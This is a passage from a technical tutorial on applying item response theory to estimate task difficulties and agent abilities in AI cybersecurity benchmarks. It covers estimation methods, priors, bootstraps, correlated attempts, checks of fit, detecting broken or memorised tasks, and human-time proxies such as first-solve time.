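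A ceiling below 1 means that even an agent of unlimited ability would sometimes fail. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a limit set by the task and the software around the agent. In a security benchmark, it could reflect a server that sometimes fails to start, a check that fails at random, or a time limit too short for the build. If such a fault spoils a quarter of attempts regardless of the agent, the ceiling is 0.75. A provider's safety filter fits less well, because the ceiling applies to every agent, while a filter may block one company's model but not another's.

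A floor or ceiling also changes what difficulty means. At θ = b, the chance of passing is halfway between the two limits. With no floor and a ceiling of 0.8, that is 40%, and an agent needs an ability about 0.5 logits above b for a 50% chance (if a = 1). With a ceiling of 0.4, no agent can reach a 50% chance.

Evidence for a ceiling comes from repeated failures by very capable agents, and small pools have few such agents. Suppose the best agent has a 95% chance of solving a task under a model without a ceiling. It will fail at least one of four attempts 19% of the time. With a true ceiling of 0.8, that figure is about 59%. A single failure therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling, and four attempts by one agent rarely can. For flag, exploit and repair tasks, it is usually better to fix the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1 and look for broken tasks in the logs.

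### Fixing the zero and the unit

Adding the same constant to every θ and every b changes no prediction, so the Rasch likelihood has no unique maximum. Unless the analyst fixes the zero point of the scale, a fitting program may fail to settle on a solution or may return an arbitrary one.

The two-parameter model leaves the unit free as well. An agent with ability 1.2 has log-odds of 1 on a task with difficulty 0.2 and discrimination 1. If we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination, the log-odds are still 0.5 × (2.4 − 0.4) = 1. Liu and colleagues describe abilities and difficulties as identifiable only "up to an affine transformation", meaning that we can shift and stretch them freely. A common remedy is to give abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A difference of 1 on that scale is one standard deviation of ability, and we have to multiply it by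 the task's discrimination to convert it to logits. This is another reason not to compare difficulties from a Rasch fit and a two-parameter fit directly.

If the scale's zero is the pool's average ability, it moves whenever the pool changes. Adding an agent with ability 2.4 to a pool of eleven agents that averages zero raises the average by 0.2. Recentring then lowers every difficulty by 0.2, though no task has become easier. To keep the same scale over time, evaluators can instead fix the average difficulty of a set of tasks that every agent will attempt.

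### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

There are several ways to estimate the abilities along with the difficulties.

*Joint maximum likelihood* treats every ability and difficulty as an unknown number and searches for the combination with the highest likelihood. The program can alternate between holding the abilities fixed to solve for each difficulty and holding the difficulties fixed to solve for each ability. The method is fast because, as the review *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes, it requires no integrals.

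Its weakness is that collecting more data may not remove the error. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) reports that the error persists whenever the number of respondents or the number of items stays fixed. In AI benchmarks, the number of respondents, here the models, usually stays fixed, so each new task adds some results but also a new unknown difficulty.

A case with two agents shows the size of the error. Suppose two agents attempt many tasks once each, and the first is stronger by δ logits. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to measure the gap. Under the Rasch model, when exactly one agent passes a task, it is the stronger agent with probability σ(δ), whatever the task's difficulty. With δ = 1, that is 73% of these tasks. But joint maximum likelihood also has to estimate the difficulty of each of these tasks from one pass in two attempts, and it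 places every one exactly halfway between the agents. At that difficulty, the stronger agent passes with probability σ(d/2), where d is the estimated gap. Matching the observed 73% requires d/2 = 1, so the estimated gap is 2 logits instead of 1, however many tasks are added.

The distortion shrinks as each task collects more attempts. With K agents and one attempt each, a standard approximation is that the scale stretches by a factor of K/(K − 1), which is 2 for two agents and 1.09 for twelve. Four attempts per agent should reduce the distortion further, because each difficulty is then estimated from more data. For a table as full as CWE-bench's, with 44 attempts per task, the distortion is small compared with the random error in each difficulty.

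*Conditional maximum likelihood* avoids the problem by using only probabilities that don't contain the unwanted parameters, like σ(δ) in the two-agent case. Educational testing usually follows Rasch in conditioning on each person's number of correct answers. With few agents and many tasks, it makes sense to condition on each task's number of passes instead. This removes the difficulties and gives sound estimates of the abilities, which the analyst can then use to solve for each difficulty as in the worked example. The method requires the totals to be sufficient statistics, so it works for the Rasch model but not for the two-parameter model with unknown slopes.

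*Marginal maximum likelihood* assumes that the abilities come from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over it. For each agent, the program computes the probability of its results at many possible abilities and weights them by how common the distribution makes each ability:

L(b) = ∏ over agents of ∫ (probability of the agent's results given θ and b) × φ(θ) dθ

where φ is the normal density. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) presents the conditional and marginal methods as the usual cures for the inconsistency. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, explain that psychometricians have preferred the marginal method for this reason. They also show that a constrained version of joint estimation becomes accurate when the numbers of people and items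 both grow, even with many responses missing.

Neither justification fully applies to 8 or 20 agents. Marginal estimation works well when there are many respondents drawn from a population. A pool of leading models is small and not randomly drawn, and it may have clusters, like the three tiers in CWE-bench. If a bell curve is fitted to eleven such agents, its shape is mostly an assumption. There are far more tasks than agents, so it is easier to estimate the distribution of task difficulties and average over that, while treating each agent's ability as a separate unknown.

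*Bayesian estimation* puts a distribution, the prior, on every unknown and combines it with the likelihood:

posterior ∝ likelihood × priors

The posterior describes which values remain plausible given the results. A sampling program draws thousands of complete sets of abilities and difficulties from it, and their spread shows the uncertainty. For *SecProbe*, Luo and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model by sampling, with four independent chains of 1,000 retained draws each. They accepted a fit only if R̂, a standard diagnostic ratio for agreement between chains, was below 1.01 for every parameter. Liu and colleagues also used sampling for their pooled table.

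*Variational inference* approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each unknown, adjusted to match the posterior as closely as possible. It is much faster than sampling on large tables, but it tends to understate uncertainty because it can ignore how errors in different parameters are correlated. The speed is necessary for a study as large as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), which covers 1,000 models and the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A table of 11 agents and 250 tasks is small enough for sampling to be practical, so there is little reason to accept the approximation.

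### How the methods perform with few agents

Duan and colleagues compared several methods on software engineering benchmarks, including two benchmarks with only 14 models each. In each comparison, they fitted the task parameters on about three-quarters of the models, then used results on 10% of the tasks to predict the remaining models' scores on the whole benchmark. *Kendall's τ* measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

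| Method | SWE-bench Full: τ | SWE-bench Full: average error in score | SWE-bench Pro: τ | SWE-bench Pro: average error in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.32 | 12.0 points | 0.43 | 16.5 points |
| Sampling | 0.78 | 7.3 points | 0.85 | 8.4 points |
| Variational inference | 0.93 | 28.1 points | 0.87 | 22.6 points |

Maximum likelihood ranked the models poorly. Variational inference ranked them best of the three but missed their scores by more than 20 points on average. Sampling had the smallest score errors. These results support using sampling in small pools, but the test measures how well each method recovers agents' scores and only indirectly how well it estimates task difficulties. Sampling also loses its advantage in one of the larger pools, SWE-bench Lite with 35 models, where maximum likelihood had a higher τ (0.72 against 0.65) and a smaller error.

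Zhou, Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 12 language models and 41,871 questions. They ranked the models separately on two halves of their test data. With both maximum likelihood and sampling, the two rankings had a τ of 0.97, meaning they disagreed on one of the 66 pairs of models. Almost any method can rank twelve models with so many questions, but estimating four parameters for each question from twelve answers is much harder.

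Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested the stability of their neural-network version of the model by refitting it on random subsets of the data and comparing the question parameters with those from the full set. With 30%, 50% and 70% of the data, the correlations for difficulty were 0.90, 0.74 and 0.95. The correlations for discrimination were between 0.74 and 0.82. The researchers see these figures as evidence of stability. But if they removed only whole questions, as their description suggests, each remaining question kept all twelve of its answers, and its parameters should hardly have changed. A correlation of 0.74 for difficulty is low in that case, and because it is lower with 50% of the data than with 30%, it suggests that the fitting process itself adds noise.

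### Why a small pool favours the Rasch model or strong priors

In the Rasch model, an attempt gives the most information about a task's difficulty, 0.25 units, when the chance of passing is 50%. With eight agents and one attempt each, the standard error of a difficulty estimate therefore can't be below 0.71 logits, even if every agent has a 50% chance of passing. This minimum is 0.58 with *SecProbe*'s twelve calibration agents and 0.30 with CWE-bench's 44 attempts, and it would be 0.06 with a thousand models.

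The two-parameter model also estimates a slope, or discrimination, for each task from the same attempts. For CWE-bench's 250 tasks and 11 agents, it has 509 free parameters instead of 260. The slope estimates may be imprecise. If the true discrimination were 1, twelve attempts by the three agents in the worked example would give it a standard error of about 1.0, as large as the slope itself. Estimating the slope would also raise the standard error of the difficulty from 0.61 to 0.69.

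Fitting the slope by maximum likelihood to the observed 3, 2 and 0 passes gives a discrimination of 2.9 and a difficulty of 0.68. If the weakest agent had passed once instead of never, the discrimination would be 1.5 and the difficulty 0.47. Changing the result of one of the twelve attempts therefore roughly halves the discrimination, so ranking tasks by such estimates would mostly reflect chance.

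The Rasch model solves this by fixing every slope at 1, which we can think of as an infinitely strong prior. A less drastic option is a prior that allows the slopes to vary but makes extreme values unlikely. In *SecProbe*, the prior for discrimination has a median of 1 and puts 95% of its weight between about 0.4 and 2.7. Applying *SecProbe*'s priors for discrimination and difficulty to the worked task, with abilities still fixed, lowers the best-fitting slope from 2.9 to about 1.4. With the one extra pass, the priors lower it from 1.5 to about 1.1. The slope now depends much less on a single attempt, mainly because the prior strongly influences the estimate.

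Priors also affect difficulties, most strongly at the extremes. The next table shows how normal priors centred on zero affect two Rasch difficulties from the three-agent example.

| Prior on difficulty | Task with 5 passes in 12 | Task with 1 pass in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 3.01 |
| Standard deviation of 2 | 0.76 | 2.46 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 0.61 | 1.77 |

*SecProbe* uses the prior with a standard deviation of 2. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* uses the narrower one, but 1,000 models answer each question there, so the data outweigh the prior. Its fitted difficulties reach 7.12, and estimates from two separate groups of 500 models correlate at 0.99. In a pool of three agents, the same narrow prior pulls a hard task's estimated difficulty from 3.0 down to 1.8. An analyst who copies default settings from a large study can therefore shrink the difficulty estimates for the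 hardest tasks in a security benchmark without noticing.

*Analysing Standard Progressive Matrices (SPM-LS) with Bayesian Item Response Models* recommends priors that penalise absurd values, such as 1,000 logits, but leave the range from about −3 to 3 largely alone. A hierarchical prior also estimates the average and spread of the difficulties from the tasks. If the 250 tasks vary widely, the prior widens and pulls extreme estimates inwards less. *HBMIRT*, which introduces software for such models, reports that hierarchical priors give less biased and more accurate estimates than either maximum likelihood or fixed priors, particularly in small and medium samples. *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model* (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022) studies a hierarchical two-parameter model designed for small samples and to avoid unintended shrinkage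 of the estimates. These studies come from educational and psychological testing, where even a small sample often has far more than 20 people. They support the approach but don't show that it can give usable slope estimates from a dozen agents.

More attempts per agent also make the difficulty estimates more precise, which helps when no further agents are available. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of adding to a pool of 100 respondents who each give a single pass or fail per item. Adding 50 respondents who give a probability of success for each item produced slightly more accurate item parameters than adding 100 more pass-or-fail respondents. A security agent can't report its own probability of capturing a flag, but its pass rate over repeated attempts approximates it. Repeated attempts don't make the pool of agents more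 varied, however, and estimating a slope still depends on having agents at several levels of ability.

A sensible default for 8 to 20 agents is a Rasch model with a hierarchical prior on task difficulties, fitted by sampling. A two-parameter model with a strong prior on the slopes serves as a check.

Luo and colleagues ran a check of this kind for *SecProbe*. They fitted their two-parameter model, a Rasch model and a hierarchical two-parameter model to the same results and compared the three. The hierarchical model lets each agent be stronger or weaker in particular programming languages and categories of vulnerability.

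| Model | Rank correlation of abilities with the two-parameter fit | Shared tasks among the next 20 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.96 | 16 |
| Hierarchical two-parameter | 0.98 | 18 |

The ability estimates barely depend on the choice of model. If the rankings cover the twelve calibration agents, a correlation of 0.96 is what we would see if each agent swapped places with one neighbour. The overlap in selected tasks is perhaps more informative, because the selection rule favours tasks with high discrimination and the Rasch model gives every task the same discrimination. Sixteen of the 20 selected tasks were still the same, which suggests that the selection depended mostly on difficulty.

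Luo and colleagues don't report how well the difficulty estimates agree across the two fits. Ability estimates agree more easily, since each rests on hundreds of tasks, while each difficulty estimate rests on only twelve outcomes. Anyone using the difficulties should therefore compare them directly and look closely at the tasks whose estimates change the most.

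## Checking the fit and stating the uncertainty

### Tasks that every agent passed or failed

A task that no agent has passed has an infinite maximum-likelihood difficulty. Maximum-likelihood fitting matches the expected number of passes to the observed number, and under the Rasch model the expected number is above zero at any finite difficulty. For the same reason, a task that every agent always passes has a difficulty of minus infinity. If a program prints a finite value for either task, the value comes from a prior or from the point where the search stopped.

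CWE-bench has 20 tasks that all eleven agents failed on all four attempts. To say anything about how difficult these tasks are, we need the agents' abilities, which we can derive from the chances of solving the median task that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report for each tier. The eleven agents' abilities average zero on our scale, which puts the median task's difficulty at −0.37.

| Tier | Agents | Chance on the median task | Logits above the median task | Ability |
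|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 77% | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| Middle | 2 | 61% | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Lower | 5 | 42% | −0.32 | −0.70 |

If we give the difficulty of an unsolved task a normal prior centred on zero, its most probable difficulty is 2.9 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, 4.0 when it is 2, and 5.5 when it is 5. The 44 failures are the same in each case, so the differences come only from the prior.

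Reporting a bound on the difficulty is more honest. With the abilities in the table, a task of difficulty 2.9 would produce 44 failures in a row about 5% of the time, and an easier task would do so less often. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the difficulty is above 2.9, so a top-tier agent has at most about a 12% chance of passing. The results don't set an upper limit on the difficulty, since the task could be impossible for these agents. The bound is much weaker in a small table. If eight agents of ability zero each fail a task once, we can only say that its difficulty is above 0.8.

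Some analysts remove these tasks before fitting. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the answers of 114 language models to 20,986 multiple-choice and preference questions. They dropped 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, mostly questions that all of them got right. They checked by hand the 27 that all of them got wrong, because the answer key might be wrong. Dropping a task that every model fails doesn't affect the other maximum-likelihood estimates, since the task gives no information about which model is stronger. But a published list of difficulties that omits such tasks is missing the hardest ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues keep them in their chart and draw them as hollow circles.

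An agent's ability also has no finite estimate if the agent had the same outcome on every task. The Rasch fit in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* covers 192 agents on 89 command-line tasks. For 22 of the agents, the outcome was the same on every task, so the lab's chart places them at its edge.

### What a bootstrap measures

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count 66 CWE-bench tasks above the strongest agent's ability, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78, or 19% to 31% of the benchmark. They computed the interval from 300 *bootstrap* refits. A bootstrap imitates repeating the study by drawing a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, and fitting the model again. What the interval means depends on whether they redrew tasks, attempts or agents, which they do not specify.

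Redrawing tasks, or a task bootstrap, shows how the results might change if the benchmark's builders had written a different 250 tasks of the same kind. This suits a count such as the 66 tasks above the line. If 26.4% of all such tasks lie above it, the number in a random draw of 250 has a standard deviation of 7, giving an interval of about 52 to 80. The published interval is almost as narrow, so it may account for little uncertainty beyond the sampling of tasks. A task bootstrap is a poor measure of the uncertainty in a single task's difficulty, because every copy of the task has the same 44 outcomes and its estimate moves only when the agents' estimated abilities shift slightly. Related tasks, such as several built from one repository, should stay together in the redraw.

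Redrawing attempts within each pair of agent and task measures how much chance in individual runs affects the difficulty estimate. It misses this variation when all the attempts agree, because redrawing from four failures always yields four failures. In the hand-worked task with 3, 2 and 0 passes, this bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.49, compared with 0.61 from the Rasch formula, because the weakest agent's four failures never change. Simulating new attempts from the fitted probabilities avoids the problem for tasks with mixed results. With only one run per pair, as *SecProbe* appears to have, redrawing always returns the same result and can't measure the variation between runs.

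Redrawing agents is the most relevant choice for task difficulties because it shows how much each estimate depends on a few agents with particular strengths. It also keeps each agent's repeated attempts together. But eleven agents is a small pool. A redraw contains about seven different agents on average, with some counted twice or more. Any given agent is absent from 35% of redraws, and in those refits a task that only that agent ever solved has infinite difficulty. The analyst also has to keep the zero of the scale fixed across redraws.

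An agent bootstrap can't represent models unlike those in the pool. It also treats the agents as independent draws, although many share training data or methods. Land and Bikel excluded any pair of models whose results correlated at 0.8 or more, but still consider the effective number of independent models to be below 114.

### Repeated attempts are worth less than their number

The standard errors so far assume that attempts by one agent on one task are independent once we know θ and b. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this kind of assumption on 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. They counted how often all of an AI system's runs on a task had the same outcome. The independence model predicted about 60%, but the actual figure was 83%.

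Another cause of this gap is that the model behind the 60% figure predicted success from how long a task takes people, without a separate difficulty for each task. A task that is unusually hard for its length will produce more unanimous failures than such a model predicts, even if the attempts are independent. Fitting a difficulty for each task would account for some of these failures.

CWE-bench allows a rougher comparison with fitted difficulties. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and failed all four on 68, so its attempts had the same result on 82% of tasks. The same was true of 74% of tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The published pass rates imply that task difficulties have a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 2.5 logits. If difficulties are normally distributed with that spread, the Rasch model predicts that all four attempts should have the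 same result on only about half of the tasks. An exact prediction would require simulating from the fit, but the gap is large for GPT-6 Astra and still noticeable for DeepSeek.

Attempts agree because the match between an agent and a task involves more than two numbers. An agent may know the trick that a challenge requires, in which case it will probably succeed every time, or it may not know it and keep failing. Nguyen and Fithian represent this by letting the chance of success vary randomly between pairs, even when θ and b are the same. The number of passes then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. If the correlation between two attempts is ρ, the variance of the number of passes in n attempts is

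Var(c) = n p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information. The next table applies this to the hand-worked task, which three agents attempted four times each.

| Correlation between attempts | Design effect | Four attempts are worth | Sixteen attempts are worth | Standard error of the difficulty |
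|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.02 |

If we assume a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval for the task's difficulty widens from (−0.4, 2.0) to (−1.2, 2.8). By the rough calculation for CWE-bench, this correlation would make about 80% of the sets unanimous, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's record but too high for the other two agents. At this correlation, repeats can never provide more information than 1.7 independent attempts, so running another agent improves a difficulty estimate far more than running the same agents again.

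The correction is also large for CWE-bench. The standard error for a task of median difficulty is about 0.32 if its 44 attempts are independent and 0.54 if they have a correlation of 0.6. In the second case, two tasks near the median have to be about 1.5 logits apart before we can be confident which is harder, and the lower bound on an unsolved task's difficulty drops from 2.9 to about 2.0. These errors are still small compared with the spread of difficulties across the benchmark, so the broad division into easy and hard tasks is much more reliable than the order of tasks with similar difficulties.

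### Why AUC is a poor check

Researchers often judge a fit by its *AUC* (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the fitted model gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

This measure combines two kinds of knowledge. With agents a and a′ and tasks t and t′, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* writes it as

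AUC = P(θ_a − b_t > θ_a′ − b_t′)

where a passed t and a′ failed t′. If every task has the same difficulty, the difficulties cancel out and the AUC becomes the probability that the successful agent is the stronger one. That probability can be high in any pool with strong and weak agents. The paper demonstrates the problem on its own table of 497 agents by replacing the fitted difficulties with poor ones.

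| Difficulty given to each task | AUC | Task pairs within a benchmark in the fitted order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average for its benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same constant for all tasks | 0.715 | 0% |
| Fitted values, shuffled | 0.610 | 50% |

The second and third rows score 0% because they give every task in a benchmark the same difficulty. An analyst who saw only the AUC of 0.806 might miss this and think that the difficulties were informative. The fitted value of 0.937 also comes from the same outcomes that the model was fitted to.

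Testing on held-out outcomes can detect overfitting, but it doesn't show how much of the AUC comes from the estimated task difficulties. Stanford AIMS Lab held out a fifth of its Terminal-Bench data and found an AUC of 0.921, almost identical to the 0.920 on the data used for fitting, which is good evidence against overfitting.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Doubling every θ − b would raise a predicted chance of 77% to 92% but leave AUC unchanged.

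### Better checks of the fit

*Rank agreement* between two separate difficulty estimates directly measures how well the data order the tasks. The analyst can split the agents into two groups with a similar range of ability, fit the model to each group and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of difficulties. Splitting the attempts instead, with two of each agent's attempts in each half, inflates the correlation because both halves contain the same agents with the same strengths and gaps.

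A *held-out log score* tests the model's probabilities, which rank agreement does not. The analyst hides some outcomes, refits the model to the rest, and uses it to calculate the probability p that each hidden attempt passes. The score is the average of −log p for the hidden passes and −log(1 − p) for the hidden failures, taken over all hidden attempts. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. The analyst should hide all of an agent's attempts at a task together, because otherwise the model is fitted to near-copies of the outcomes used to test it.

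Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of their responses and compared the fitted model with two simpler predictors.

| Predictor | Held-out log score | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of correct answers | 0.427 | 65% |
| Each question's own rate | 0.339 | 71% |
| Four-parameter model | 0.271 | 76% |

The second row is a demanding baseline because it already uses each question's difficulty. For a security benchmark, the analyst should also include a predictor that knows each agent's pass rate but treats all tasks alike. This corresponds to the constant-difficulty baseline, which had an AUC of 0.715. If a fit can't beat it, the estimated task difficulties aren't useful for predicting results. Land and Bikel's predicted probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the observed rates by about one percentage point on average. The fit tended to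 be worse on groups of questions with more suspected errors in the answer key (rank correlation of 0.75 across 32 groups).

Nguyen and Fithian weight every system-task pair equally, so a pair that was run many times can't dominate the score. They calculate the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores over 79 families of related tasks instead of over individual runs. Grouping tasks by family matters even more in a small table of security results, where a few related tasks could make one model look better than another.

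To find out which tasks fit badly, we need *residuals*. For each agent, the standardised residual is the observed number of passes minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation:

z = (c − np) / √(np(1 − p))

The hand-worked task had a difficulty of 0.84 whether the three agents passed 3, 2 and 0 times or 0, 2 and 3 times, but the residuals are very different in the two cases.

| Ability | Expected passes | Residual with 3, 2 and 0 passes | Residual with 0, 2 and 3 passes |
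|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | −2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 2.4 |
| Sum of squares | | 1.8 | 11.5 |

If attempts are independent, a sum of 11.5 or more would occur by chance for roughly 0.3% of tasks that follow the model. If attempts have a correlation of 0.6, the squares are divided by the design effect of 2.8, and the figure rises to about 13%. In a benchmark of 250 such tasks, about 32 would then have a sum this large by chance, and an analyst who ignored the correlation would investigate many tasks that have nothing wrong with them.

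Correlations are a simpler check on item fit. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that under the Rasch model, success on any task must correlate positively with the total score, and no two tasks can be negatively correlated. They flagged questions that broke these rules in nine AI benchmarks, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. A sound task can also produce a negative correlation, for example if it needs a skill the others don't. With eleven agents, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.3, so a mildly negative value is weak evidence of a fault.

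### Broken and memorised tasks

If a faulty check rejects every correct solution, every attempt at the task is recorded as a failure, and a high b fits those failures perfectly. If every agent has memorised a task's answer, a low b fits the results just as well. In both cases the difficulty estimate accounts for the fault and leaves no residual, so no statistic based only on the results table can separate these tasks from ones that are truly hard or easy.

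Faults that affect agents unequally are easier to find. The inconsistent CyberGym tasks that Ding and Wu identified can penalise an agent for following the description correctly, so stronger agents may fail them more often than weaker ones. In the Rasch model, the probability of success always rises with ability, so the fit gives such a task a higher difficulty and large residuals.

Land and Bikel used this pattern to detect wrong answer keys. For each question, they fitted one curve with a ceiling of 1, which lets strong models approach certain success, and one with a ceiling of 0, where success becomes less likely as ability rises. They flagged questions that the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong answers in the key, according to a language model that weighed other models' arguments for each answer. The next table shows how precision among the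 top 100 changed with smaller pools. It also includes a much simpler rule, which ranks questions by how many of the ten strongest models' answers differ from the key.

| Models in the pool | Two-curve comparison | Disagreement among the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models or fewer, the elaborate method had no clear advantage. These figures come from the worst 100 of about 19,000 questions, so precision in a benchmark of 250 security tasks could be very different. For a pool of 8 to 20 agents, it is probably enough to list the tasks that the strongest agents failed and weaker agents passed, then read the logs.

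The flagged questions also helped identify a model that may have been trained on the answers. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses) agreed with the suspect answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with contamination but not proof of it. A security agent that keeps passing tasks with faulty checks, while stronger agents fail them, would also be worth checking for contamination. If a few weak agents pass hard tasks because they memorised the solutions, those passes can also appear as large positive residuals.

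These checks can flag a task, but they don't identify what is wrong with it. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) describes its method as a first filter for human reviewers. The method does not distinguish a wrong answer key from ambiguous wording or a question that measures something else.

When a fault affects all agents alike, the analyst needs a separate estimate of how hard the task should be. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* predicts difficulty from features of the task, mainly its text, and subtracts the prediction from the fitted difficulty. Both are measured in standard deviations within the benchmark. For the SWE-bench task with missing instructions, the residual is 1.46 − 0.05 = 1.41, so the task was harder than predicted. For the task with suspected contamination, it is −0.51 − 0.05 = −0.56, so the task was easier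 than predicted.

Both residuals have the sign expected from the tasks' faults, but an earlier audit had already identified the two tasks. The predictions have a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the fitted difficulties, so the residuals are widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If they follow a bell curve, around 6% of all tasks would have a residual above 1.41, and 27% would have one below −0.56. Searching by residual might have flagged the first task for review but would almost certainly have missed the second.

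## Comparing fitted difficulty with measures known in advance

An *a priori proxy* is a measure of difficulty that an evaluator has before any agent attempts the task. In security, the most common one is the time people need to complete the task. Others come from competition organisers or from the bug itself. A proxy gives a value even for a task that no agent can solve. But it doesn't measure how often agents fail, so an evaluator using it in place of fitted difficulty needs to know how closely the two agree.

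### First-solve time

Zhang and colleagues conclude that first-solve time is a strong indicator of how hard a Cybench task is for agents. At least one of their eight models solved 8 of the 11 tasks that took the first human team 11 minutes or less. No model solved any of the other 29 tasks without extra guidance. Among the 11 short tasks, the relation between first-solve time and difficulty for agents is much weaker.

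| Challenge | First-solve time in minutes | Models that solved it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Loot Stash | 2 | 6 |
| Urgent | 4 | 0 |
| Skilift | 5 | 2 |
| Flag Command | 6 | 2 |
| Packed Away | 6 | 7 |
| It Has Begun | 7 | 1 |
| Dynastic | 9 | 8 |
| Glacier Exchange | 9 | 0 |
| Missing Bits | 9 | 0 |
| Primary Knowledge | 11 | 4 |
| Eval Me | 11 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, whereas a reliable proxy would give a value near −1. All eight models solved Dynastic, which took the first team 9 minutes, and none solved Urgent, which took 4. With only 11 tasks, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so a moderate relation is still possible. The longer tasks don't help test this, because every model failed all of them. First-solve time separated very short tasks from the rest, but these results don't show that it predicts difficulty within either group.

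One reason may be that first-solve time is the fastest team's time, and that team may have had several people working in parallel. A commenter on *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a 2025 study that relied on these times, pointed out that a typical expert would take longer than the fastest team. The study's author agreed.

The first-solve time can be much shorter than the median team's time. Suppose the median team needs 90 minutes for a challenge, and the logarithms of the teams' times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. The fastest of 831 teams, the number that entered GlacierCTF, would finish in about 10 minutes. The fastest of 4,493 teams, the number in the HackTheBox competition, would need about 7. If the standard deviation were 1.5 doublings, the fastest of 831 would need only about 3 minutes. A challenge that depends on a trick a few teams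 have seen before could have such a spread, and its first-solve time would then make it look easy even though the median team needs 90 minutes.

Cybench's four source competitions also kept different records. HackTheBox published no first-solve times, so Zhang and colleagues used the earliest timestamp among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, counted from the start of the competition. That figure includes any time the team first spent on other challenges. For MOTP, a challenge from HKCert, they knew only that four teams had solved it 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. The organisers had released a second wave of challenges after 4 hours. Zhang and colleagues assumed from MOTP's "easy" label that it was in that wave, so they recorded a first-solve time of 52 minutes. If MOTP was available from the start, the correct figure is more than five times as long.

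### Experts' working time

A more direct measure is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used this time to express AI systems' abilities in human terms. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collected about four attempts per task from software engineers and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

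METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its figures probably overestimate how long an expert takes, because the engineers know much less about the task than a professional doing equivalent work in their own job. Counting only successful attempts may underestimate the time for hard tasks, since it ignores engineers who worked for hours and then gave up.

Security evaluators more often rely on estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that an expert would need 14 hours to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The best single run by an AI system completed 22 steps, which would take an expert about 6 hours. The run therefore covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the estimated expert time. The ten remaining steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step.

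AISI also grades smaller tasks by the expertise they require, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Assigning these labels costs much less than timing people, but they don't rank tasks that share a label. Tasks that require more expertise also don't always take longer. Someone who knows a rare weakness in an encryption scheme might exploit it in five minutes, while a task that any data analyst could do might take all afternoon.

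Another cheap option is to ask a language model how long a task would take an expert. Liu and colleagues did this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, giving them the descriptions of Cybench tasks. Both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, their estimates fell in too narrow a range to separate the longer tasks well.

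### Points, severity and features of the bug

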